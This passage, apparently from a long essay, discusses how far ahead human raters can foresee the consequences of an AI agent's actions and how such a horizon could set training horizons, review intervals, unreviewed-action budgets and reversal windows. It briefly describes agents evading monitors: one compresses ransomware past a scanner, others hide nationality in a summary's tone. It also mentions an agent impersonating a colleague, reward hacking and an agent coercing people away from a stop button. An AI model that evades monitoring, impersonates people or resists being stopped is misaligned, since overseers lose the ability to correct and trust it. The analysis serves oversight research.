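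Few teams have 150 raters. A team that only wants to know how well its own five raters predict can leave out the $\rho_R/R$ term, because it isn't generalizing to other people. If all five raters judge every action and the correlation between predictions about one action is the same as before, the team would need about 625 actions, which it could spread over several months.

### Rare harms

Even a study of this size would reveal almost nothing about rare disasters. If one action in 1,000 destroys customer data, 1,225 actions would include about one such case. The baseline's Brier score would be about 0.001, so even a perfect rater couldn't beat it by 0.02. By the same formula, the study would need about 7,800 actions to show that a perfect rater was better than the baseline, and more for an imperfect rater.

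The researchers could add destructive actions to the sandbox sample until they make up half of the actions. This would show whether raters can tell destructive actions from safe ones, but the raters' stated probabilities would need correcting for the lower rate of destructive actions in real use. A rater who says 90% in this sample is giving odds of 9 to 1. If only one real action in 1,000 is destructive, those odds become 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. A warning from this rater would be worth investigating, but it would nearly always be a false alarm.

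The correction assumes that raters pay as much attention when disasters are rare as when half the actions are disastrous, which seems unlikely. A better test would hide a few disastrous actions among hundreds of ordinary ones, but it would take much longer and would cover only the kinds of disaster the researchers had thought of.

### Consequences nobody listed

The same problem affects ordinary outcomes. If the researchers' list covers only crashes and wrong invoices, whether a rater foresees garbled names has no effect on their score. A list can also give away answers. A rater who is asked whether the nightly program will fail learns that there is a nightly program.

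Raters should therefore describe the consequences they expect, with probabilities, before they see the list. After the test, people who haven't seen these answers can look for any difference between the changed and unchanged copies, whether or not it was on the list. For each delay, the study can then report the share of actual consequences that raters had named in advance. Without the probabilities, a rater could get a high share by naming every consequence they could think of.

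AI could help the researchers write a longer list. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work out the consequences of four uses of AI, such as a chatbot companion. In 30 runs per use, the agents produced 86 to 110 consequences, which reduced to 27 to 47 distinct risks. Human experts named fewer risks, and these were typically less systemic but judged more likely. The comparison doesn't show which of the risks will materialize, so the longer list isn't necessarily accurate.

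Two teams can search the copies independently to estimate roughly how many consequences they both missed. Suppose one team finds 40 consequences, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's consequences. If it also found half of all the consequences, there are 60 in total, since it found 30. Together the teams found 50, so they missed about 10. The true number missed is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the same obvious consequences.

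### What a sandbox leaves out

A sandbox can reproduce some late consequences. By moving the clock forward, the shop can run three months of nightly programs and month-end reports in a few hours and watch the backup expire. The sandbox can't reproduce the code that other teams will write in those months, or customers who leave because the shop got their names wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also lists external effects that remain after someone restores a system. If the agent emails customers, restoring the database doesn't unsend the messages, and a sandbox that blocks outgoing mail doesn't show how customers would react.

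These omissions could make the measured horizon too long or too short. If the sandbox reproduces only scheduled events at three months, a rater who knows the schedule will appear to foresee that period well. But a rater who correctly expects real customers to leave will get a worse score, because customers don't leave in the sandbox.

The shop could observe some of the missing effects through a staged release, in which it applies a change to a random group of customers and waits before extending it to the rest. This works for a redesigned page but less well for a schema change, because all customers' data may be in the same table. A staged release is also slow and puts real customers at risk, so the shop could use it only for a few fairly safe changes.

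Those few changes would still help check the sandbox. Suppose the sandbox reproduced 18 of the 20 faults that appeared on the first day of the staged releases, but only 4 of the 15 that appeared in the third month. The shop could then use sandbox results for the first day, but it shouldn't use them to claim a three-month horizon.

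## Whether one number can summarize a rater's foresight

A study that scores predictions at several delays produces a list of skill scores for each rater. Reducing the list to a single horizon is useful in practice. The shop's owners could compare two engineers' horizons and repeat the test every year to see whether they were growing. They could also write a horizon such as "one week" into a rule more easily than a graph of scores.

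A single number can also attract attention that a graph of many scores wouldn't. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes researchers and Wall Street investors poring over METR's chart of AI time horizons, and AI companies competing for the highest value on it. The chart is the closest precedent for a rater's horizon, and METR has written unusually openly about the chart's faults.

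### METR's time horizon as a precedent

A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes with a given probability. Kwa, West and colleagues calculated it in three steps in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

1. Skilled people attempted the tasks. The geometric mean of their successful times became a task's length, $t$, and researchers estimated the length where they had no usable times.
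2. Each AI attempted each task about eight times.
3. The researchers fitted a curve for each AI, in which the probability of success falls as tasks get longer:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

When $t = h$, the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls with length. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

$$t_{80} = \frac{h}{4^{1/\beta}}$$

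On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Both figures come from the same curve, and they are far apart because the curve is shallow. Their ratio is about 11, which implies a slope of about 0.58. With a slope of 1, the same 50% horizon would have come with an 80% horizon of 72 minutes.

Occasional failures at very easy tasks are one reason for shallow curves. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) refitted the curve for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, as if it had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The new curve was steeper, which nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours, but reduced the 50% horizon, the headline number, from 12 hours to 9. If researchers read a rater's horizon off a fitted curve, better predictions about the first minute might likewise shorten it.

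Estimates near the top of the task range are especially uncertain. METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them take people eight hours or more. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where it would stop succeeding. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, its estimate for that model fell from 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because of a few research-engineering tasks.

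In a progress report, METR (2026) called even the expanded set nearly saturated. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried the notice "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If a rater still has skill at the longest delay tested, any estimate of how much further their foresight extends needs the same caution.

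METR's time horizon measures what an AI can complete, and we can't infer from it what a person can foresee. METR stresses that the horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an AI can work alone. An agent with a 16-hour horizon might finish the shop's schema change in ten minutes, and the rater who approved it might have no idea what would happen the next day.

The precedent does show that one number can track change well. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days, so the choice of threshold hardly affected the trend. They also trust the trend more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers every model's result. Similarly, if all the shop's raters judge the same actions, a hard set will distort comparisons between them less than it distorts each person's horizon.

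### Thresholds and crossing curves

The threshold matters more when the shop has to choose between raters. Suppose Nadia knows the database in detail, and Tom knows how other teams use its data. The skill scores in this example are invented.

| Delay | Nadia | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| One day | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| One week | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| One month | 0.00 | 0.20 |

With a threshold of 0.5, Nadia's horizon is one day and Tom has no horizon. With a threshold of 0.25, Nadia's is still one day but Tom's is one week. The ranking reverses because their curves cross somewhere between a day and a week.

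Which rater has the higher average depends on how the four scores are weighted. With equal weights, Nadia leads Tom by 0.35 to 0.31, but if the score at one month counts double, Tom leads by 0.29 to 0.28. It is more useful to compare their scores at both short and long horizons, which shows that Nadia should judge changes whose damage would appear within a day and Tom should judge those whose damage would come later.

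Such crossings occur in comparisons of people with AI. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value than the human below that budget and worse value above it. In a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, the estimates for six AI models ranged from \$0 to \$3,300. METR considers its estimate of the human costs very uncertain. The shop could use the same idea to find the delay at which a rater's forecasts become better or worse than an AI assistant's.

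Nobody knows how often raters' curves cross. For AI systems, summarizing each one with a single number may lose little information. METR found that a fit with one slope for all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than one with a separate slope for each. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) compared the same two fits on 12 measures of accuracy in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and the shared slope did better on all but one. If the slope is the same for every AI, the curves can't cross and the ranking is the same at every threshold.

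The true curves may still have different slopes, because estimating a separate slope for each AI adds noise that can outweigh a real difference. The researchers could run a similar test on raters by fitting one shared rate of decline, then a separate rate for each rater, and checking which fit better predicts skill on held-out actions. If the separate rates don't improve the predictions, there is little reason to report more than one number when comparing raters within a domain.

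A flat curve causes trouble even if it never crosses another one. If skill falls by $b$ for every tenfold increase in delay, an error of $e$ in the skill score changes the estimated horizon by a factor of

$$10^{e/b}$$

An error of 0.05 changes the horizon by a factor of 1.8 if $b$ is 0.20, and by a factor of 10 if $b$ is 0.05. In the second case, a very small difference in the rater's skill could change the horizon from one week to ten.

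Nguyen and Fithian found that, in METR's data, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Domains, units and tools

If a study combines several kinds of outcome into one horizon, the result depends on the proportion of each kind. For example, if a rater foresees crashes well and customer complaints badly, and both outcomes have the same baseline error, the combined horizon will be longer when crashes make up a larger share of the outcomes.

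| Delay | Crashes | Complaints | Half of each | 20% crashes, 80% complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| One day | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| One week | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| One month | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

With a threshold of 0.25, the same rater's horizon is one week if half the questions concern crashes and one day if a fifth do. A shop that relied on the one-week figure would overestimate the rater's foresight about complaints and underestimate it about crashes.

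Real differences between domains can be much larger. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reports that AI time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. Among people, Tetlock's nuclear specialists outperformed generalists on nuclear questions, but his border specialists had no such advantage on questions about borders.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's benchmark also overstates what AI can do in ordinary work. Naam cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The benchmark and the internal data could both be accurate, since real work is messier than benchmark tasks, but a company that planned its staffing around the benchmark would be disappointed. A rater's horizon measured in a sandbox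 could mislead the shop in the same way.

A rater's horizon can be measured in minutes or in the agent's actions. If an agent takes one action a minute, a horizon of ten minutes is also a horizon of ten actions. If a new version works ten times as fast, ten minutes covers a hundred actions, so the old horizon can't hold in both units. Which one still holds depends on why the rater's predictions fail. The number of actions should matter if they fail because the agent's later actions interfere with the earlier one, and clock time should matter if they fail because customers react or other teams edit the code. Researchers could run the agent at two speeds and check whether the rater's skill falls at the same number of minutes or the same number of actions.

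Counting actions can also mislead when the actions are repetitive. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. Likewise, if an agent renames 1,000 files by one rule, a rater who understands the rule can foresee all 1,000 actions, but this doesn't show that the rater can foresee the thousandth action of a complicated repair.

A horizon also needs a description of the people measured and the conditions. METR measures task length by the time that people new to a project would need. When Kwa and colleagues compared contractors new to one of METR's own projects with the programmers who maintained it, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. An average over raters can be just as hard to interpret. If three raters have a horizon of one day and two have a horizon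 of 30 days, the average is 12.6 days, which is far from any rater's horizon.

Payment can change the result too. Kwa and colleagues calculated a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours for their human contractors, although the contractors could earn money for up to eight hours on a task. The researchers think this figure is too low because the payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up. A rater's measured horizon could likewise depend on how much the study paid for careful answers and on the tools and time it allowed.

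### Skill that comes back

A single horizon makes most sense if skill falls steadily with delay. Nguyen and Fithian explicitly make the equivalent assumption for AI, that success always falls as tasks get longer, because otherwise the 50% horizon may not be unique. Sometimes there is no decline. METR notes that on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, an AI's success rate didn't depend on a job's price, even though price should be a decent proxy for length.

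For raters, the most likely exception is a slow trend that becomes visible only after a volatile period. Suppose a rater predicts how many milliseconds various database changes will add to an order page's load time. On the first day, most of the slowdown follows from the code, which the rater can read. After a month, programmers have fixed the worst delays, and the remaining differences depend mostly on sales campaigns and traffic. After a year, changes that keep every old record have made the tables so large that the page loads slowly regardless of traffic.

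If the rater foresees the predictable part perfectly and nothing else, their skill is the predictable share of the variance:

$$\text{SS}(d) = \frac{V_{\text{predictable}}(d)}{V_{\text{predictable}}(d) + V_{\text{unpredictable}}(d)}$$

| Delay | Predictable variance | Unpredictable variance | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| One month | 1 | 9 | 0.10 |
| One year | 36 | 9 | 0.80 |

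With a skill threshold of 0.3, the longest delay at which the rater passes is one year, but the longest delay before the rater's first failure is one day. Stopping at the first failure is safer, as with the month-end report, but the shop might then ignore a correct warning about next year's storage.

Wesselkamp and colleagues use the term "return of skill" for cases in which forecasts lose skill past their horizon but later regain it. In their simulation of two animal populations, the seasons made the future predictable again after an unpredictable period. If a rater's skill returns, and the later questions aren't just easier, the best summary is a list of the periods in which the rater has skill, such as "up to a day, and again at a year".

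### When to use a curve, a surface or a lower bound

A skill curve shows the rater's score, with its uncertainty, at every delay tested. It is enough to compare raters or divide work between them within one domain. Readers can apply their own threshold and see where raters' curves cross or where skill returns after falling. Nguyen and Fithian likewise regard an AI's full success curve as a more complete summary than its 50% horizon. Wesselkamp and colleagues plot the horizon against the error tolerance, which is nearly as informative when skill falls steadily. When skill returns at longer delays, however, such a plot still gives only one delay for each threshold.

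A curve for one kind of action can't show what will happen when the agent's work becomes more complicated. For that, the researchers need a surface, which gives skill for each combination of delay and complexity. A simple version, with $d$ in days and $k$ for the number of other programs an action affects, is

$$\text{SS}(d,k) = a - b\ln d - ck - g\,k\ln d$$

The last term allows skill to fade faster for complex actions. With a threshold of $m$, the horizon at each level of complexity is

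$$H(k) = \exp\left(\frac{a - ck - m}{b + gk}\right)$$

If $a$ is 0.5, $b$ is 0.08, $c$ is 0.1, $g$ is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.2, the horizon is about 43 days for an action that affects no other program, 5 days for one that affects one, and less than 2 days for one that affects two. A surface is worth estimating if the agent does both simple and complex work, or is about to start doing more complex work, but is unnecessary if all the actions are about equally complex.

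The third option keeps one number for each domain but makes it deliberately cautious. At each delay, the researchers calculate the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval for skill:

$$L(d) = \widehat{\text{SS}}(d) - 1.645 \times \text{SE}(d)$$

The cautious bound is the longest tested delay for which $L(d)$ is at least the margin at that delay and at every shorter one tested. In the earlier example with 80 schema changes and five delays, a margin of 0.1 gives an ordinary horizon of one week. The cautious bound is one day, because the lower end at one week is only about 0.05.

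A cautious bound is adequate when someone needs a simple limit and overestimating foresight would be worse than underestimating it. It is a bad way to rank raters, because a rater with fewer test cases gets a wider interval and therefore a shorter bound. It also leaves out any skill that returns beyond the bound.

### Whether fuller summaries cost too much

Estimating a skill curve takes a small team little more work than estimating a single horizon, though a surface may be harder. Finding where skill falls below a threshold requires scores at several delays, and those scores already make up the curve. To estimate METR's horizons, Kwa and colleagues used over 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours, and the same data gave them each AI's full success curve. A team saves more work by testing only one delay. If the shop will always review changes after a week, it can ask whether raters have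 enough skill at one week, and it doesn't need a horizon.

The objection is much stronger against a surface. Suppose the shop has three domains and three levels of complexity, giving nine groups of actions. Under the earlier assumptions, detecting an advantage of 0.02 in Brier score over the baseline needed 1,225 independent items, so nine groups would need 11,025. Few shops could collect that many. Detecting an advantage of 0.05 needed only 196 items, or 1,764 for all nine groups. If 20% of actions cause a fault, that advantage is a skill of about 0.31. A coarse surface could therefore identify the groups in which raters have substantial foresight, but it would not measure small differences between groups.

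The shop could get by with even less data per rater by assuming that skill declines at the same rate for every rater in a domain, and estimating only each rater's overall level. METR's experience with slopes suggests that this assumption may also improve predictions when data are scarce. But it rules out the possibility that two raters' skill curves cross, so the shop should test it before choosing between Nadia and Tom.

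## Using a measured horizon to limit an agent's autonomy

Suppose the shop's study finds that its raters can foresee faults from schema changes one day ahead but not one week ahead. The owners could use that result to help set four limits on the agent.

| Limit | What the shop measures | What it restricts | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training horizon | How many steps ahead overseers can judge a plan | How many steps of real reward count toward each action in training | Damage from a single step |
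| Checkpoint interval | How long the agent can work before raters' predictions lose their skill | The time or number of actions between reviews | Late effects of actions already taken |
| Actions allowed without review | How often each kind of action causes harm that raters didn't foresee | Which actions the agent takes alone, and how many | Actions that are harmful only in combination |
| Reversal window | When harm appears and how soon somebody notices it | Actions that the shop couldn't undo for that long | Effects outside the shop, such as emails |

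Nobody appears to have used a measured horizon to set any of these limits. Researchers have tried short training horizons in small experiments, applied a reversibility rule to recordings of agents at work, and used simulations to test whether agents ask before acting. Companies already set checkpoint intervals, but on other grounds.

A horizon measures only how far ahead raters' predictions beat the base rate. To set a limit, the shop also needs to know how often the agent causes harm and how serious the harm is. Raters with no skill may be good enough if the agent causes harm once in a million actions, but even skilled raters may approve too many harmful actions if it causes harm once in five.

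### The training horizon

MONA trains an agent on real rewards for $M$ steps and uses an overseer's approval in place of everything later. Suppose a task requires looking $L$ steps ahead, and the overseer can foresee $H$ steps beyond the point the agent has reached. As a rough rule, the agent can learn the task only if

$$M \geq L - H$$

$M$ also has to be smaller than the number of steps in the shortest reward hack. Suppose the task needs 12 steps of foresight and the overseer has 5, so $M$ must be at least 7. If the shortest hack takes 6 steps, no value of $M$ is both useful and safe. If the overseer could see 7 steps ahead, $M$ could be 5, which is short enough to prevent the hack. Designers could measure $H$, but they would still have to guess the length of the shortest hack.

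This limit doesn't prevent a single step from doing damage. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise keeping each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and safely below the size at which one step could do unacceptable damage. One database command is a natural step for the shop's agent. A script with 200 commands could also count as one step, but few overseers could evaluate it.

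A cutoff at $M$ steps is stricter than the discount that ordinary training applies to later rewards. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a reward 20 steps away still counts for 12% of its value, while a reward beyond the cutoff has no direct effect. When $M$ is greater than 1, a reward beyond the cutoff can still have an indirect effect, because it influences how the agent behaves at later steps, and that behavior affects the reward for the current action. Farquhar and colleagues find this effect hard to predict but expect it to be less dangerous than ordinary training.

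In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers list limited planning horizons among the design choices that can make an AI system safer but can't ensure its safety. They expect a naive version to produce agents that can't plan far ahead, and they suggest approval as a remedy. They also note that most methods of limiting an agent's optimization were untested in frontier systems, with MONA the notable exception. But the MONA test used two-step tasks, so it tells us little about where to set $M$ for an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

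Heath tried horizons of one and four steps in the gridworld and left experiments on longer horizons with overseers of varying quality to future work. Designers would need such experiments to translate a measured horizon into a value of $M$.

A designer could also limit how far ahead the agent plans while it runs. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent that plans only $N$ steps ahead but keeps acting indefinitely. It never acts for a benefit that would arrive more than $N$ steps later, so people should find it easier to foresee where its actions might lead. If $N$ were within the raters' horizon, every benefit the agent pursued would be too. Side effects might still fall outside that horizon. For example, deleting the old name column takes one step, but the loss appears months later. Holtman's proposal is purely theoretical.

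### The checkpoint interval

To set a checkpoint interval, the shop could ask raters to predict the state of its software after the agent has worked for an hour, a day or a week. If their predictions remain skillful for up to two hours and up to 40 actions, the agent should stop for review at whichever limit it reaches first.

A checkpoint prevents further actions but doesn't undo earlier ones. If the agent deletes the old column in the first minute, a review two hours later may find nothing wrong. Errors also tend to surface late. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* analyses 95 failed runs, in which the original error typically occurred 18% of the way through and the median gap before a visible symptom was 67% of the run. In a run of 50 actions, the error would come around action 9 and the symptom more than 30 actions later, so a reviewer at action 10 would have to find the error without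 the symptom. These figures are approximate because an AI model annotated the runs.

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed current practice. They collected 306 responses from people who build agents between July and October 2025, and 86 of these concerned systems in production or pilot use. For the 60 systems with data on this question, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. (The abstract gives the 68% figure as "at most 10 steps", while the results section has "fewer than 10".)

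This doesn't show that ten steps is a safe interval. In interviews, developers said they limited steps because the problem was complex, the agent's plans were unpredictable and responses had to be quick. None of these reasons is a measurement of how far ahead people can foresee consequences, although unpredictable plans are related to it. Pan and colleagues recruited participants partly through their own professional networks and warn against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

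In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests the fall came from a doubling of the user base and from people returning to more tightly defined work after the holidays.

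Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. That may be true of completing tasks, but the data don't measure whether people could foresee the results. People may also intervene less because they have stopped checking.

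### A budget of unreviewed actions

Suppose 0.2% of the agent's unreviewed actions cause harm that raters didn't foresee, and the owners will tolerate a 5% chance of at least one such harm between reviews. If the actions are independent, the usual formula for cumulative risk gives

$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^{25} = 4.9\%$$

For 26 actions the risk is 5.1%, so the budget is 25 actions.

The shop is unlikely to know the rate this precisely. If it found two such harms in 1,000 actions, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.024% to 0.72%. The budget would be more than 200 actions at the lower rate and 7 at the higher one.

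The 5% also applies to each interval separately, so after 20 intervals of 25 actions, the chance of at least one harm is about 63%. Reviewing the agent's work between intervals lowers that chance only if the reviews prevent harm or lead to safer later actions.

Correlated errors make the calculation misleading even when the average rate is right. Suppose the agent occasionally misunderstands an instruction, so that all 25 actions do harm in 0.2% of intervals and none do in the rest. The chance of any harm in an interval is then 0.2%, far below the 4.9% that the formula gives. But when harm occurs, the shop has 25 faults to repair at once, and one of them may be the loss of the backup it needs to repair the others.

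Actions on the same unfamiliar system may also share a higher risk. Suppose the risk per action is 0.1% in 95% of intervals and 2.1% in the other 5%, when the agent works on an unfamiliar part of the database. The average risk per action is still 0.2%, and with a budget of 25 actions, the average chance of harm in an interval is 4.4%. In the intervals spent on the unfamiliar part, however, the chance is 41%.

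Some actions are harmful only in combination. For example, one action might shorten how long the shop keeps backups, and another might delete the old name column. There are 300 pairs among 25 actions. If each pair has an independent 0.02% chance of causing a harm that neither action would cause alone, the total risk rises from 4.9% to 10.4%. To keep it below 5%, the owners would have to cut the budget to 15 actions.

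One severe outcome can matter more than all the others combined. If each harm costs $500, the expected loss over 25 actions is $25. If one harm in 50 instead destroys the customer database at a cost of $2 million, the expected loss is about $2,000. A study of 1,000 actions would probably not include such a case. The shop should therefore prevent the agent from taking actions that could destroy the database without review, however much of the budget remains. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed do something similar. One agent that investigates software failures has read-only access and writes reports for engineers, so it can't change the live system.

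The budget should probably count changes to the outside world rather than steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent that needed information from a colleague named Alex Turner. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. In 22 minutes and 98 actions, the agent made only two changes outside its own workspace, the new name and the misdirected message. Both came early, so a review after 25 actions would probably have been too late to prevent either.

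### Whether the agent stops to ask

If the shop relies on the agent to recognize which actions need review, the limit works only when the agent asks. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios. In one pair, a user asks the agent to clean up a downloads folder, and the proposed action is either moving a file to the trash or deleting it permanently.

When the action was irreversible, models chose to go ahead less often, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model. This is encouraging, though some of the pairs also differed in something besides reversibility.

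Every model stopped to ask less often when it did the task itself with simulated tools than when it judged a proposed action, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Some of this drop may be harmless, because the tool version didn't show the proposed action and a model could choose a safer one. Still, the shop shouldn't rely on an agent's answers about when it would ask.

Explicit rules worked much better. Three models that Pochampally tested with written policies had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy rates for each type of correct decision) of 97.3% to 100%. "Ask before deleting any column" is therefore probably a better instruction than "ask before doing anything risky". The shop could also enforce the rule outside the model by requiring a person's approval before the database accepts the command.

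### How long an action must remain reversible

If raters can foresee faults only one day ahead, the shop has to be able to undo or tolerate any fault that appears later. The required reversal window is

$$W \geq t_{\text{appear}} + t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{restore}}$$

Suppose 95% of lost-data faults appear within 80 days, people usually take two weeks to notice them, and restoring the data takes three days. The window should then be at least 97 days, so a backup that expires after 90 days isn't enough. A 97-day window still wouldn't cover the remaining 5% of faults, or any that people are unusually slow to notice.

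The shop also needs to know which actions it can undo. Waghmare and Sufi's November preprint, *Can You Undo It?* (2026), sorts agents' tools into five reversibility classes. R0 covers tools that only read, and R1 covers changes that the user can reverse exactly. R2 covers changes that can be reversed except for a limited difference that the user accepts. Destructive actions within a closed system go into R3 by default, while R4 includes sending content to outsiders and any tool the classifier doesn't recognize.

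For exact restoration, Waghmare and Sufi require that a complete record of the earlier state exists, that the user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change in the meantime. Deleting a public message doesn't meet the last condition, because people may already have read it.

The draft classification covered 536 tools, and a review of a sample shows how uncertain such judgments are. Sufi reviewed 150 tools with AI assistance and rated 148 of them. Of those ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. Sufi approved AI proposals in batches for 139 of the ratings, so even the matches aren't independent confirmation. The draft put 31 of the sampled tools in R1, but the review put only two there. A shop that relied on the draft might therefore wrongly assume that it could exactly reverse many actions.

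Waghmare and Sufi also applied a version of their rule to recordings of 2,158 agent runs. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. Their rule would have required approval for all 29 actions, while a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have caught 18. Their rule covered the other 11 only because it treats the agent's web requests as a possible way for data to leak.

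In 1,209 runs without an attack, the reversibility rule would have required approval 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times, so the reversibility rule didn't reduce interruptions. Nobody reran the agents with the rule in place, and all the recordings came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The test therefore doesn't show whether the rule would prevent harm.

Undoing an action can also become more damaging with time. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file erased a colleague's later edits. Dropping a table the agent had created also deleted a row added later, even though the database then looked exactly as it had at the start. If the shop restored its whole customer table after three months, it would lose every address change customers had made in the meantime. Keeping the old name column beside the new ones would be safer, because the shop could repair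 the names without touching anything else.

### Monitoring and rollback as substitutes

One objection to all of these limits is that people don't need to foresee damage if they can notice it quickly and reverse it. Experienced users of Claude Code seem to work this way. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of Anthropic's report, use of automatic approval rises from 20% among new users to over 40% among experienced ones. The newsletter Latent Space puts the second figure at over 50% and adds that experienced users interrupt the agent almost twice as often as new ones. Farquhar and colleagues also advise developers of current systems to improve monitoring before resorting to MONA, because today's agents can do only limited damage.

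This objection is convincing for faults that appear quickly and are easy to repair, such as a crashed nightly program. Evidence from failed runs supports it less well for other faults. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs and found that 72% contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of runs, and none of the responses removed the error. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have fixed the problem in only 35 runs. In 56, the error lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it leaves out cases in which monitoring worked.

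Monitoring can also become less reliable if developers train the agent against it. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending ransomware, malicious software that locks people's files until they pay. A scanner catches the malicious code, and further training teaches the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. They argue that MONA would give the agent no incentive to learn this, because compressing the code wouldn't look more useful to the overseer. The example is hypothetical, but agents in the loan experiment used a similar evasion when they hid nationality in the tone of a summary.

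### Fast agents and the cost of strict limits

A time limit offers little protection if the agent can do a lot before time runs out. An agent that takes ten actions a second would use up a budget of 25 actions in 2.5 seconds. Holtman worries that a very capable agent could overwhelm people's ability to stop it, and proposes an automatic stop when a measure of the agent's ability to achieve its goals gets too high. He also proposes a stop after a fixed number of steps, in case the people in charge become unable to intervene.

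In Holtman's design, the agent plans as if these stops didn't exist, so it has no direct incentive to disable them. It could still have an indirect one, for instance if it planned to coerce people and expected them to try to press the stop button. For the shop's agent, limiting the number of changes would be a more practical safeguard than measuring power. The shop would have to count each command in a script separately, or the agent could make thousands of changes in one approved step.

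Strict limits also make agents less useful. If the shop's agent takes 1,000 actions a day, a budget of 25 means 40 reviews a day, or 3 hours and 20 minutes of work at five minutes each. Google DeepMind's researchers expect users to want fewer interruptions as agents become more reliable, and they warn against burdening people with needless decisions. A stricter limit could also make the shop less safe, because a tired rater may approve more unsafe actions.

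Reviews take much less time if the limits depend on the kind of action. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 actions only read files that contain nothing sensitive. If the budget applies only to the other 100, the shop needs four reviews a day, which take 20 minutes in total. This saves time only if the actions are classified correctly, and the 75 matches out of 148 suggest that they often won't be. The Google DeepMind researchers recommend measuring both the safety gained and the performance lost, in conditions as close as possible to real use.

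### Measuring again for each new model

Raters who have learned how one model tends to behave may mispredict the next one. Pan and colleagues found that newer models can break existing workflows, which leads some teams to keep old models running. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes but also act in ways that raters haven't seen before. The shop should therefore treat its old limits as unverified whenever the model changes, or after major changes to the agent's tools or the approval screen.

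The shop needs a lot of data to justify returning to the old action budget. If the new agent takes 1,500 independent actions without any unforeseen harm, the shop can be about 95% confident that the rate of unforeseen harm is below 0.2% per action. Reaching 1,500 actions takes 60 intervals at 25 actions between reviews, or 300 if the shop cautiously starts with five, though it could raise the budget gradually as evidence accumulates. This evidence covers only harms that have had time to appear.

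Late consequences are the hardest part to measure again. Observing real outcomes three months after an action takes three months, and by then the shop may have replaced the model. Sandbox tests can reproduce scheduled events sooner, but not the code that other teams will write. While it waits, the shop can use short checkpoint intervals and keep its long reversal windows. The windows are less likely to need changing, because they depend mainly on when faults appear and how quickly people notice them. But if the new model causes faults that take longer to appear than the old one's, the windows will be too short.
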